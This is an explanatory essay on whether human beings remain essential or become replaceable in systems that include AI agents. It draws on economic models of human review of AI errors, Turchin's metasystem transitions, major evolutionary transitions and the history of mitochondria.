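# Human beings as parts of larger systems that include AI: essential or replaceable?

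## What it means for a part to be essential or replaceable

Human beings live and work as parts of larger systems such as firms, armies and states. Some of these now include AI agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through software or other tools. Some writers expect people and AI systems to form a further level of organisation in which people remain essential, as cells are to a body. Others expect machines to replace people in such systems once the machines do the same work better or more cheaply.

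A *collective system* is a group of people, machines or both whose coordinated activity achieves things no member achieves alone. Collective systems can also combine, and the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called the integration of several systems under a new level of control a *metasystem transition*. A *component* is a member of a collective system, considered in terms of its role. A kind of component is *essential* if the system would fail or do much worse without it and no substitute is available. It is *replaceable* if something else could fill its role without requiring more resources, even if no one has replaced it yet.

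"Essential" and "replaceable" apply to kinds of parts. A hospital can hire another nurse when one leaves, but it closes if it loses all its nurses. The dispute about AI is about whether human beings as a kind are essential or replaceable, not the familiar fact that one employee can be replaced by another.

A component can also be neither essential nor replaceable. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into all useful work. Machines could then do everything, but they don't, because computing power is finite and some of it earns more elsewhere. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as energy and science, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which can stay fixed while the rest of the economy expands. Machines eventually enter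 all bottleneck work. The economy could grow without supplementary work, but some of it may be left entirely to people because machines would cost more.

### Three ways of being needed

A part can be essential *for the work*, *by rule* or *by purpose*. A restaurant needs its cook for the work, because nothing else there can produce dinner. A will in English law needs two witnesses by rule. A camera would record the signing better, but the will would still be invalid without them. A school needs its pupils by purpose, because they do none of the teaching but are the reason the school exists.

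People lose these places in different ways. The cook keeps a place until something else cooks as well for less money, and the witnesses keep theirs until Parliament changes the law. The pupils' place depends on whether the people who run and fund the school keep caring about pupils. One person may also hold a place for two reasons. A doctor who must sign a prescription contributes judgment and satisfies a rule. If the judgment is no longer needed, it may take years before anyone notices that only the rule keeps the doctor there.

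Most of the argument about AI concerns work, and economists put it in terms of complements and substitutes. A complement makes another component more valuable, while a substitute takes its place. In the model of AI-accelerated AI research in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shortage of one input can hold back the whole output if the inputs are complementary enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats human checking as such a complement. It argues that once AI agents make execution cheap, the scarce input is the human capacity to verify results and take responsibility for them.

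In Restrepo's economy, checking is like any other task that computing power can do at some finite price. The disagreement is therefore a factual one about whether any essential task is beyond machines at every price. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to Restrepo, preserves human labour in a world of unlimited computing power only by assuming that at least one essential physical task is. Catalini and colleagues do not think the human checker's position is secure either, because automating junior jobs removes the practice through which people become good checkers, and senior experts turn their knowledge into training data for their successors.

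### Needed, present, in control, faring well

It is easy to have some of these four things without the others, though people often confuse them. The cotton planters of the American South needed enslaved workers, who had no say in how the plantation was run and fared terribly. An absentee shareholder has some control over a firm without setting foot in it or doing any of its work. A household cat is present and fares well, and the household would function without it.

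In Restrepo's model, waiters and potters stay at work and average wages end up higher than before AGI, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports the contrast from which Restrepo took his title: if half the workforce stopped turning up today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy nobody would miss them.

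Parts whose work a system needs can gain some control by threatening to withhold that work. Nurses have little leverage individually but a great deal together, if they can organise and if nobody can force them back to work, as an enslaver can force an enslaved worker. Being essential as a kind therefore gives power only under further conditions. This supports the *control objection*, that people may remain in a system, even as necessary parts, without controlling it.

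### When a system keeps a component

A system run for its output does better with a component when the component's contribution, minus its cost and any loss from delays it causes, is greater than the best substitute's. Leaving the role empty counts as a substitute with a net contribution of zero.

In a hypothetical firm, AI agents do 100 tasks a day, each worth 10. They get 5% of the tasks wrong, and each error costs 100. A human reviewer would catch 60% of the errors, but would cost 150 a day and slow the work to 90 tasks a day. Later the agents improve and get only 1% of tasks wrong.

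| | 5% errors, no reviewer | 5% errors, reviewer | 1% errors, no reviewer | 1% errors, reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of tasks done | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Cost of errors that get through | 500 | 180 | 100 | 36 |
| Reviewer's pay | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Net per day | 500 | 570 | 900 | 714 |

At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer earns the firm an extra 70 a day, so the firm keeps the reviewer. At 1%, the reviewer costs the firm 186 a day. With error rate e, the firm nets 1,000 − 10,000e a day without the reviewer and 750 − 3,600e with the reviewer. The two are equal at e = 250/6,400, or about 3.9%. The reviewer is equally skilled at both error rates but loses the firm money at the lower one because the rest of the system has improved.

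The same effect occurs with genes. Biologists call a gene essential if the organism cannot survive without it, but *Recent advances in the characterization of essential genes* (2024) notes that the label is meaningful only for a stated environment and also depends on which other genes are present. *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes* (2020) tested 728 essential genes in budding yeast and found that the cell could do without 124 of them, about 17%, after changes elsewhere in its genome. Conversely, *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* (2025) found that 45 of 175 worm genes previously classed as non-essential were essential in at least one of three wild strains. A claim that people are essential is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the system, the date and the other parts.

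Whether a firm keeps the reviewer also depends on how much each error costs. If each error cost 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even error rate would fall to about 0.39%, so the firm would keep the reviewer if the agent's error rate were 1%. Firms may therefore keep reviewers for a long time, even as agents improve, if they respond by giving the agents higher-stakes work.

A cheap substitute is a more immediate threat. Suppose the error rate is 5% again and the firm could buy checking software that costs 10 a day and causes no delay. Because the software is cheaper and faster than the reviewer, it would have to catch only 16% of errors to match the reviewer's 570, while the reviewer catches 60%. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI used to check AI may share its blind spots and so create false confidence, in which case the software might not catch even 16% of the errors that matter.

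The principle is much older than AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the defective fraction exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells his example of a television maker. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a finished set cost $30, so inspection saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company inspected every circuit anyway and wasted $17.76 on each set. Deming hoped factories would improve their processes until they could stop full inspection. Papadakis, an inspection specialist writing in 1985, found several cases in which that had not happened over a long period and inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

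A firm must also know whether its AI's error rate is above or below the threshold. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes a case where checking is no longer worthwhile once the error rate drops below about 0.85%. To establish such a rate with 95% confidence, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors, so the firm needs a reviewer to find out whether it can stop checking. Guessing the rate is risky. When Lijo understated the drafting system's error rate tenfold in a small experiment with an AI reviewer, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

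Real reviewers make mistakes, so unlike the invented reviewer, they can make results worse. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases passed on. In its environmental case study, the reviewer needed an accuracy of about 93%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) turns this point into a rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. Review is worthwhile only if the probability that a figure is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. If reviewers are inaccurate or expensive enough, this threshold falls to zero or below, and no figure is worth reviewing, however doubtful.

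The loss from delay is harder to estimate than the fixed figure of ten tasks suggests. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) treats human attention as a queue in which every minute spent on one draft holds up all the others. The reviewer checks a draft only if its risk of error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from holding up the queue, κ the reviewer's effectiveness and K the loss from a missed error. In one worked case, riskier drafts became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer then rationally passed unread any draft with less than about a one-in-three chance of being wrong, so the protection was largely gone even though a person was still in place.

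*GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, shows how much a firm might save by skipping review. Lijo notes that OpenAI's announcement of the test described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that the gain for GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times once the time for expert review and repair was counted.

That gap strengthens the *efficiency objection* that human components cost more or work more slowly than machines, so competing systems will remove them. The reviewer example supports only the claim about cost and speed. The claim about removal also requires rivals strong enough to punish a firm that gives up 186 a day.

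### What the sum leaves out

The firm's accounts include only the costs it pays itself. Lijo notes that the cost of a missed error often falls on somebody else, and Catalini and colleagues expect firms to deploy unchecked agents for this reason, keeping the gains while others carry the risk. Suppose the invented firm pays 20 of the 100 that each error costs, and customers pay the rest. At a 5% error rate, the firm's own net is 900 without the reviewer and 714 with the reviewer, the same as if it paid the full cost of errors at a 1% rate. It therefore dismisses the reviewer, although the net after everyone's losses is 570 with the reviewer and 500 without.

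Legal requirements change the calculation differently. If a law requires a human reviewer when the error rate is 1%, careful review leaves the firm with 714. A reviewer who approves everything at a glance catches no errors but causes no delay, which leaves the firm with 750. The law keeps a person in the role but gives the firm a reason to make the review meaningless, and reviewers of automated decisions do sometimes approve them without checking.

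The table counts the reviewer's 150 a day as a cost, but it is also the reviewer's income. At 1% errors, the firm could pay the reviewer the full 150 to stay at home and again net 750, more than it nets with careful review. The reviewer would lose no income, but might lose the sense of being missed that Restrepo thinks work used to give. However, a firm that considers only its net will pay nothing and keep the 900, unless the reviewer has some claim on the firm other than usefulness.

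## Metasystem transitions and how separate units become parts of a larger one

Before a firm can decide whether to keep a reviewer, separate people must come together into a working whole and accept a common direction. How they do so may affect whether they stay. Theorists in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things) and in evolutionary biology have described how independent units become parts of something larger.

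Valentin Turchin, who designed programming languages in the Soviet Union, developed the cybernetic theory of metasystem transitions. In the 1960s he wrote a book that treats evolution as a series of steps in control. Soviet reviewers praised the manuscript, but the publisher dropped it because of his dissident activities. An American press published it in 1977 as *The Phenomenon of Science*.

### Levels of control

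In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn define a metasystem transition as the creation of a new system, S′, that unites copies of a system S of any kind, possibly with variations, and adds a mechanism to control both their behaviour and their production. S′ is then a metasystem with respect to S. When a state turns conscripts into an army, S is the individual conscript, the chain of command is the added mechanism, and the army is S′.

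Turchin and Joslyn allow a transition without copying, with a single S, so long as a new level of control appears above it. They also find transitions in the history of computing. A mechanical calculator carries out four arithmetic operations. In John von Neumann's computer, a stored program controls those operations, and with Fortran, an early programming language, a translator produces the program. They remark in passing that a human user always stands at the top of such a hierarchy and so needs no mention. That holds for a Fortran translator, which does nothing until somebody gives it a program, but it is less certain for an AI agent that writes and runs programs in pursuit of a broad goal.

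Turchin's main sequence runs from the first moving animals to human society. Each new activity consists in controlling the one before it.

| Activity under control | New activity | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | An animal swims instead of drifting |
| Movement | Simple reflex | It pulls back when something touches it |
| Simple reflex | Complex reflex | It combines several signals before responding |
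| Complex reflex | Associating | A dog learns that a bell means food |
| Associating | Human thinking | A person imagines a tool that nobody has made |
| Human thinking | Culture | A shared language and shared rules shape what people think |

Joslyn (1986) explained in *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, a review of Turchin's book, that each metasystem transition frees something that was previously fixed. For example, an animal that cannot learn keeps its inherited responses, while one that can learn tries different responses and keeps those that work.

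Five of the six transitions take place inside a single animal. Only the last joins people into something larger, so any forecast of a further level built out of people depends heavily on it. Joslyn questioned this last transition in 1986, because a new level of control should appear after the things it controls, but mind and culture probably arose together, and other primates may have a rudimentary culture. *The Cybernetic Manifesto* (1989), which Joslyn wrote with Turchin, still places human intelligence before society.

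### The growth law

Turchin also proposed a *law of the branching growth of the penultimate level*. The penultimate level consists of the units directly under the newest controller, such as the soldiers under a command. According to the law, these units multiply and become more varied once the controller exists.

Turchin, Joslyn and their colleague Francis Heylighen explain the reasoning in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*. The first combination has to be small, because only trial and error can find it. Three parts that can each take two states have 8 possible arrangements, while thirty such parts have more than a billion. Once a workable arrangement with a controller exists, the controller can take on more units. Extra variety among the units then becomes useful, and greater variety makes a better controller more useful. A string quartet has no use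 for extra wind players, for example, but an orchestra can use a hundred varied players because it has a conductor to coordinate them. Growth in the variety of units and improvement in the controller reinforce each other until the system reaches a new equilibrium.

Their examples are the long chains of nucleotides that code for proteins, the rising number of cells in animals, and human society. Joslyn found the examples intriguing but complained that Turchin had offered little explanation. Joslyn guessed that after the transition extra copies no longer put the system at a disadvantage, so nothing holds back their exponential growth.

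The law concerns the number and variety of the units under control and leaves open what kind of unit they are, so it doesn't imply that people will multiply inside any larger system that comes to control them. In Turchin's own examples from computing, arithmetic operations were the level directly below the program, and their number grew enormously after stored programs arrived, as the law predicts. The clerks who had worked out the positions of the planets on paper did not multiply with them, because machines took over the arithmetic. In the same way, a manager who directs 90 people and 10 AI agents might later direct 50 people and 950 agents. The number of units under control would have increased tenfold while the number of people fell by nearly half.

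The units that remain also change. Turchin (1991), in *Integration and differentiation*, observes that they specialise after joining, and that the controller itself often consists of modified units. Nerve cells, for example, are specialised cells, and officers are soldiers with special training. Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, goes further, claiming that control always alters the components to improve the performance of the whole. The growth law does not guarantee that people will supply the controllers of a larger system, but if they do, as soldiers supply the officers of an army, then people collectively keep control of it even though most individuals have very little.

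### What Turchin expected of people

In the last chapter of his book, Turchin expects machines to take over all uncreative work. He calls an act creative if it goes beyond the existing system of control. Once somebody finds rules for the act, it becomes routine and machines can do it, and people move up to work that is still creative. Turchin expects the boundary between routine and creative work to keep rising, and he foresees machines that formulate scientific experiments independently. People therefore have a lasting role in his scheme only if they can always find new creative work before machines reach it.

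The chapter also addresses the fear that people in a closely integrated society will become standard parts. Turchin, a Soviet dissident, argues that a totalitarian state achieves unity by suppressing the differences between people, and so destroys the creativity its own development depends on. He argues that pure individualism leaves people without any purpose beyond themselves and eventually provokes totalitarianism as a protest. He hopes for deliberate integration that protects creative freedom, and he argues from biology that the two are compatible. Cells that joined to form multicellular organisms kept metabolising and dividing, and the organism lives through those activities. He thinks free creative action is the corresponding function of a person.

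This comparison is less reassuring than Turchin thought. The cells of a body keep dividing, but signals from the rest of the body regulate their division, and a cell that divides regardless of them may start a cancer. This fits Turchin's own definition, in which the metasystem controls the production of its parts. The cell has kept its function but lost its independence, which is close to what the control objection predicts for people.

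In the *Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn forecast that existing cultures would grow together into a world society with a world government. Some individuals would also join physically, by directly connecting their nervous systems, to form immortal "human super-beings". Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)* describes hybrids of this kind, in which the border between brain and computer would no longer matter.

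Turchin and Joslyn insist that people must be free to join or refuse, and they expect only a small part of humanity to join. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton", much as single-celled organisms do alongside animals. These people would be unable to compete with the super-beings, who would ultimately control the universe. That prospect puts some pressure on people to join, even if they are formally free to refuse.

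Turchin and Joslyn think individuals would keep their creative core inside the super-being because it is "the engine of evolution". On this view, people are essential for their creative work. If something else could create equally well, that reason would no longer hold, and people would need the system's rules or purpose to give them a place. Turchin and Joslyn also expect integrated people to change, perhaps until they differ from present-day people as much as people differ from viruses, so even successful integration might not preserve human beings in a recognisable form.

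Turchin had been less sure in 1977. He wondered whether human beings might be "unsuitable material for integration", in which case other forms of life would have to take the next step. He advised keeping as many alternatives open as possible and making sure that no control structure became the highest one permanently.

### Transitions in individuality

Biologists require more than the emergence of a controller. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, 1995) describes a small number of changes in how living things store and transmit information. After many of these changes, units that had replicated independently could replicate only as parts of a larger unit. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) revises the list. The revised list runs from the first cells and the genetic code, through cells with a nucleus, plastids (the compartments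 in which plant cells photosynthesise), multicellular organisms and colonies such as those of ants, to human societies with language.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) covers only transitions that create a new kind of individual, and sets two conditions for them. The members must have lost the ability to replicate outside the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts like a single organism maximising its own reproduction. A transition starts when a cooperative group forms. Division of labour, communication and growing dependence then turn the group into an integrated unit.

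Many groups cooperate without becoming a single larger unit, which requires that their members depend on one another and have little conflict. Bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on their colonies, but between 5% and 14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeders can manage without their soldiers. West and colleagues judge that human beings meet neither condition.

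Kinship explains much of why some groups get further than others towards becoming a single larger unit. Suppose an animal can either help a relative raise B young or raise C young of its own. Selection favours helping when r_h × B is greater than r_o × C, where r_h is the helper's relatedness to the young it would help and r_o its relatedness to its own. If its parents are monogamous for life, the young it would help are full siblings, and both values are 1/2. Selection then favours whichever option produces more young, so what is best for the helper is also best for the group.

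If the siblings have different fathers, r_h falls to 1/4. The animal still helps if it can raise five half-siblings instead of two offspring, because 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 is more than 2 × 1/2 = 1. If it could raise only three half-siblings, the total would be 0.75 and it would not help, even though the group would gain an extra member. A large enough benefit can therefore produce cooperation without removing the conflict of interest. According to West and colleagues, multicellular organisms and insect colonies have evolved only where the two relatedness values were equal, through cloning or lifelong monogamy.

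Firms and states are a long way from this. Their members are mostly unrelated, and an employee who resigns can still have children. Szathmáry includes human societies on his list partly because language was a new way of transmitting information. In *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023) emphasise the many features human cooperation shares with multicellular organisms, including division of labour, communication and interdependence. Even on that view, human groups have to restrain rivalry by social means, because they lack the close kinship that restrained it in bodies and hives.

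### Control, complexity and progress

West and colleagues separate the question of individuality from complexity, altruism and ecological impact, whereas Turchin's theory combines several such topics. In his view, complexity grows through new levels of control, and he and Joslyn propose the metasystem transition as an objective measure for distinguishing progress from regress.

The totalitarian state is a problem for measuring progress by the number of levels of control. It adds a level of control over what citizens do and think, so it should count as an advance, yet Turchin calls it a failed solution that is bound to decay. He could reply that such a state suppresses creativity and so blocks later transitions. But that would make the standard of progress whether further development remains possible, which a count of levels does not measure. Turchin also concedes that science cannot determine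 the highest goal and that people have to choose one by an act of will. He answers the worry that his picture of society as an organism might encourage totalitarian politics by saying that the possibility of vulgarising a theory is no argument against its truth.

Joslyn also objected to Turchin's language. A sentence such as "Nature's next task is to control movement" makes evolution sound purposeful. Joslyn hoped that such wording came mostly from the translation and the popular style. Loren Graham's foreword to the book supports this reading, since Graham describes Turchin as a Darwinian for whom evolution has no goals.

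Complexity can increase without any drive towards it. Szathmáry suggests a random walk beside a wall as the null hypothesis, where the wall is the minimum complexity of a living thing. In an example with eight lineages, all start at level 1, the minimum. At each step, half the lineages at every level move up one level and the other half move down one, except that those already at level 1 stay there instead of moving down. After one step, four lineages are at level 2 and four at level 1, an average of 1.5. After two steps, two are at level 3, two at level 2 and four at level 1, an average of 1.75. The average rises even though a lineage above the minimum is as likely to fall as to rise, and the simplest form is still the most common. The appearance of higher levels in the past is therefore weak evidence that another will appear.

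### Like units and unlike units

In *Liberté, égalité, fraternité*, the biologist David Queller distinguishes two kinds of transition. A *fraternal* transition joins like units, as when cells formed the first animals. An *egalitarian* transition joins unlike units, as when the ancestor of the mitochondrion came to live inside another cell. Turchin's definition starts from copies and so describes the fraternal kind best, although Sharov adds the symbiosis of dissimilar components as another route. A union of people and AI would be egalitarian, since its members differ in origin and material. *Origins of evolutionary transitions* (Clarke, 2014) describes the process in terms that don't depend on what the units are made of, so including machines does not in itself prevent a transition.

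| | Fraternal | Egalitarian | People and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Alike, exchangeable | Unlike, not exchangeable | Unlike in material, overlapping in ability |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour | Division of labour, as long as abilities differ |
| Restraint on conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence | No kinship, and possibly one-sided dependence |

Queller describes the unlike units in an egalitarian union as not exchangeable. Each member is protected because it can do something the other can't. In a lichen, the fungus cannot photosynthesise, so it cannot take over the work of its alga. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems on the products of human work, often with the aim of doing that work. If the abilities of people and AI converge, being made of different material will not protect people from replacement. The term "egalitarian" also does not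 mean that the members have equal power. Szathmáry associates it with fairness in reproduction, which he regards as the main restraint on conflict in transitions of this kind.

Partners of different kinds also need a reason to serve each other's interests. West and colleagues find that partners of different species conflict least when they pass to the next generation together. A bacterium that reaches new hosts only through its host's offspring can spread only by helping the host to breed. AI models don't spread this way, since a developer can copy a model to millions of users whether or not it benefits them in the long run.

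Where partners spread from one host to another, hosts often rely on sanctions. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that cooperate more, and some squid eliminate luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Customers who abandon a bad AI model impose a similar sanction. But West and colleagues doubt that sanctions can suppress conflict enough to complete a major transition. Sanctions would also protect people only as long as people could impose them.

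That leaves mutual dependence, which seems to arise mostly through extreme specialisation, as members lose abilities that others now supply. Certain worms can no longer excrete their own waste without the bacteria inside them, and some corals can no longer make the amino acid cysteine and get it from their symbionts. People who stop programming or navigating for themselves may come to depend on AI in a similar way. This would make AI essential to people, but people would be essential to AI only if they kept supplying something that AI systems could not get elsewhere. People now supply a good deal, including the labour behind chips and power stations, but all of it could in principle be automated.

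### The unions that survived

Turchin and his colleagues used past transitions to forecast. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Metasystem Transition Theory* reconstructs history since the Big Bang as a sequence of metasystem transitions and extrapolates the sequence to get a first glimpse of the future. Most biologists make more modest claims, but their evidence also comes from past transitions, chiefly those that lasted.

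Suppose that 1,000 pairs of species once formed close partnerships, and that in 990 of them one partner eventually took over the other's role and did without it. A biologist today would find only the ten unions that still had both partners. Those ten would not show that partners in a union are safe, because only 1 in 100 unions lasted. The definition of a union of unlike units adds to the problem, because it excludes any system that has lost one of its two kinds of member.

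West and colleagues partly correct for this by including groups that cooperate without merging, such as slime moulds and bacterial films, and Szathmáry lists "limited transitions" that had little effect on the later tree of life. These cases help explain why some unions never form or never spread. We can learn less from them about how often a partner disappears after a union has formed, since a partner that vanished early may leave no trace. But West and colleagues note that plastids have been lost several times and that some parasites have lost their mitochondria, so even parts that came through a major transition have sometimes disappeared later.

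## The mitochondrion and what biologists infer from it about people and AI

The mitochondrion, the compartment in which complex cells use oxygen to release energy, descends from a free-living bacterium. A few cells have since lost it. UT Austin's *A Break in a Longstanding Mystery about Origin of Complex Life* gives the usual account. An archaeon, a single-celled organism of the Asgard group, formed a partnership with an alphaproteobacterium, and the two eventually became one organism. In 2026 researchers at IRB Barcelona, a biomedical institute, proposed a more gradual history in which several other bacteria also contributed.

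### What the bacterium kept

The bacterium probably had thousands of genes. Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* that over 99% of them later moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes on a loop of DNA. *Precision mitochondrial medicine* gives the loop's length as 16,569 base pairs. Thirteen of the genes code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help build those proteins.

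*Mitochondrial Proteomes in Neural Cells* draws on MitoCarta3.0, an inventory that lists 1,136 proteins in human mitochondria. The mitochondrion's own genes encode only 13 of them, or about 1%. Genes in the nucleus encode the rest, and a mitochondrion cannot survive without those genes.

According to *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA*, about 800 human genes descend from alphaproteobacteria, the group of bacteria that gave rise to the mitochondrion. Only about 200 of these genes serve the mitochondrion, and the other 600 or so work elsewhere in the cell. The host therefore acquired abilities from its bacterial partner that it can now use without the partner.

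Moving a gene from the mitochondrion to the nucleus can save energy. A cell usually has one nuclear genome but many copies of the mitochondrial genome. If it has 1,000, it has to maintain 1,000 copies of each mitochondrial gene. Butenko and colleagues report that, for most genes, the move saves more energy than the cell uses to make the protein outside the mitochondrion and bring it in. That raises the question of why any genes stayed in the mitochondrion.

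One explanation is that some of the proteins are hard to bring through the mitochondrion's membranes because they strongly repel water. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* adds that the cell may send them to the wrong compartment. *MitoCOGs* discusses another obstacle, the genetic code. Animal mitochondria use a slightly different code from the nucleus, so a gene that moved to the nucleus would no longer produce the right protein. But plant mitochondria use the standard code and still have their own genes.

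Another explanation is that mitochondria keep some genes so that each one can adjust its own supply of proteins. Mitochondria release energy by passing electrons along a chain of proteins, and if the proportions of those proteins are wrong, electrons escape and form molecules that damage the cell. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* gives the example of a plant cell with about 100 plastids. If one plastid ran short of a protein and the gene were in the nucleus, the nucleus could only raise production for all 100, and the other 99 would receive a surplus. The explanation fits an observation in *Why Chloroplasts and Mitochondria Contain Genomes* that mitochondria that stop using oxygen also lose their genomes.

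Butenko and colleagues think that transport and local control each explain part of the pattern, and that history also plays a role. A gene that has just arrived in the nucleus has to be switched on there, and its protein has to be transported back to the mitochondrion, so the first version usually works slightly worse than the original. The change can still spread by chance, mostly in small populations whose mitochondrial genes mutate quickly. One gene, *atp1*, has moved to the nucleus at least 16 times, while *rps1* never has. Most major lineages have kept roughly the same set of mitochondrial genes for very long periods. Some genes may therefore remain in the mitochondrion only because moving them makes them work worse at first.

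People may keep some roles in firms for similar reasons. A nurse at the bedside has the advantage of local control, because she can respond to one patient without changing the treatment of a whole ward. A bank may keep clerks because switching to a new system would cause a year of errors. The clerks' jobs are less secure than the nurse's, since a better way of switching would be enough for the bank to replace them.

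### How some cells came to do without it

Many single-celled organisms live where there is little oxygen, such as in mud or animal guts. Mitochondria are less useful there, and in several lineages they have shrunk into simpler forms. Biologists call these *hydrogenosomes* if they still produce energy, which they do without oxygen, and *mitosomes* if they produce none.

Even mitosomes help to assemble iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many of the cell's proteins need in order to function. *On the Origin of Iron/Sulfur Cluster Biosynthesis in Eukaryotes* describes this as the only biosynthetic function found in every reduced mitochondrion that researchers had examined.

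| Organelle | Energy | Iron–sulphur clusters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | Produced with oxygen | Assembled with its help | Human cells |
| Hydrogenosome | Produced without oxygen | Assembled with its help | *Trichomonas*, a sexually transmitted parasite |
| Mitosome | None | Assembled with its help | *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea |
| None | Produced elsewhere in the cell | Assembled elsewhere in the cell | *Monocercomonoides*, from the gut of a chinchilla |

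The categories have no sharp boundaries, and a reduced organelle can regain some lost functions. *Evidence for an Independent Hydrogenosome-to-Mitosome Transition in the CL3 Lineage of Fornicates* reports that the fish parasite *Spironucleus* probably regained energy production in its organelle by acquiring genes from other organisms.

Biologists long thought that no complex cell could lose its mitochondria completely. In 2016 a team reported that *Monocercomonoides* had done so. In *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, the discoverers recount that nobody had seen even a reduced mitochondrion in it under the electron microscope, and that they found no mitochondrial proteins when they searched its genome. *Monocercomonoides* assembles its iron–sulphur clusters with a different set of proteins, called SUF, whose genes seem to have come from bacteria.

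The substitute probably arrived before the organelle disappeared. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers this from a close relative, *Paratrimastix pyriformis*, which has both the SUF genes and a reduced organelle. That organelle still takes part in other chemical reactions, so gaining a substitute for one function did not immediately make it useless. The two systems could coexist until nothing else depended on the older one.

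Later work has strengthened the case. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) searched the genomes of *Monocercomonoides* and two other members of its group, the oxymonads, for signs of mitochondria. They tested one of their methods on relatives with a reduced form of the organelle. In one of these, *Paratrimastix*, the method found 10 of the 11 known parts of the machinery that brings proteins into the organelle. It found no convincing candidates in the oxymonads. They concluded that all three species lack mitochondria and that the loss dates back about 100 million years, to when the oxymonads began to diversify. All of the roughly 140 described oxymonad species may therefore lack them.

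The evidence is negative because it rests on missing genes, and a single clear mitochondrial protein in an oxymonad would count heavily against the conclusion. But three genomes and several independent kinds of search now support it.

Living in low oxygen doesn't always lead to the loss of mitochondrial genes. Arizona State University's *Tracing how cells learned to live without oxygen* (2026) reports that biologists found a previously unknown lineage of single-celled organisms in a mudflat in Maine. They live in low oxygen, yet some have among the most complex mitochondrial genomes ever found. Their close relatives, the Breviatea, have very reduced mitochondria with no genome.

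Biology therefore offers a precedent for both sides of the dispute about people and AI. Mitochondria have lasted for about 1.8 billion years in nearly all complex cells, and no known cell that lives on oxygen has lost the mitochondrial genome. The oxymonads show that a part can be essential for most of that time and then become replaceable. For that to happen, their surroundings had to make the organelle's main job unnecessary, and genes acquired from other organisms had to take over another job that was still vital.

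The order of events also matters. Anything that replaced a fully working mitochondrion would have to provide oxygen-based energy and iron–sulphur clusters, among other things. Once the organelle had lost most of its functions, a much smaller change was enough to replace it. This suggests that a component becomes easier to replace as its role narrows. A pharmacist who advises patients, spots dangerous combinations of drugs and signs for the medicines is harder to replace than one who only signs. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) observes that the lower-level units in major transitions have repeatedly become simpler, so parts of a well-integrated whole may tend to become easier to replace.

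### What a union needs before selection can act on it

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses the mitochondrion as a precedent for the future of human beings. His argument rests on the premise that natural selection can adapt a whole only if wholes of that kind differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on their differences to their offspring.

Honeybee colonies meet the condition. They differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble their parents because they come from the same queen's line. Human societies also differ and compete, but they don't produce daughter societies that resemble them in this way. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. He thinks human societies are extremely unlikely to become anything like beehives,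 because individuals have too much to gain by breaking burdensome group rules.

He thinks a union between people and AI is much more plausible. An obvious initial difficulty is that two separate partners do not reproduce as a pair, and selection on pairs cannot explain how they began to. Rainey's solution is *ecological scaffolding*, in which the environment imposes reproduction and inheritance on a group that lacks these abilities.

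An experiment in his article shows how this works. The experimenters used two strains of a bacterium that differed only in colour, one glowing green and the other red. An equal mixture looked yellow. They put a mixture into each of 60 wells on a plate and treated each well as a community. Every 48 hours they discarded the 30 communities furthest from yellow and used each of the remaining 30 to start two new ones. This procedure made the communities reproduce, although the bacteria had not evolved any way to reproduce as a community.

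Green cells grew faster than red ones. When the experimenters chose the surviving communities at random, green had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they chose by colour, the mixture survived, because selection on the communities overcame the advantage green cells had within each one.

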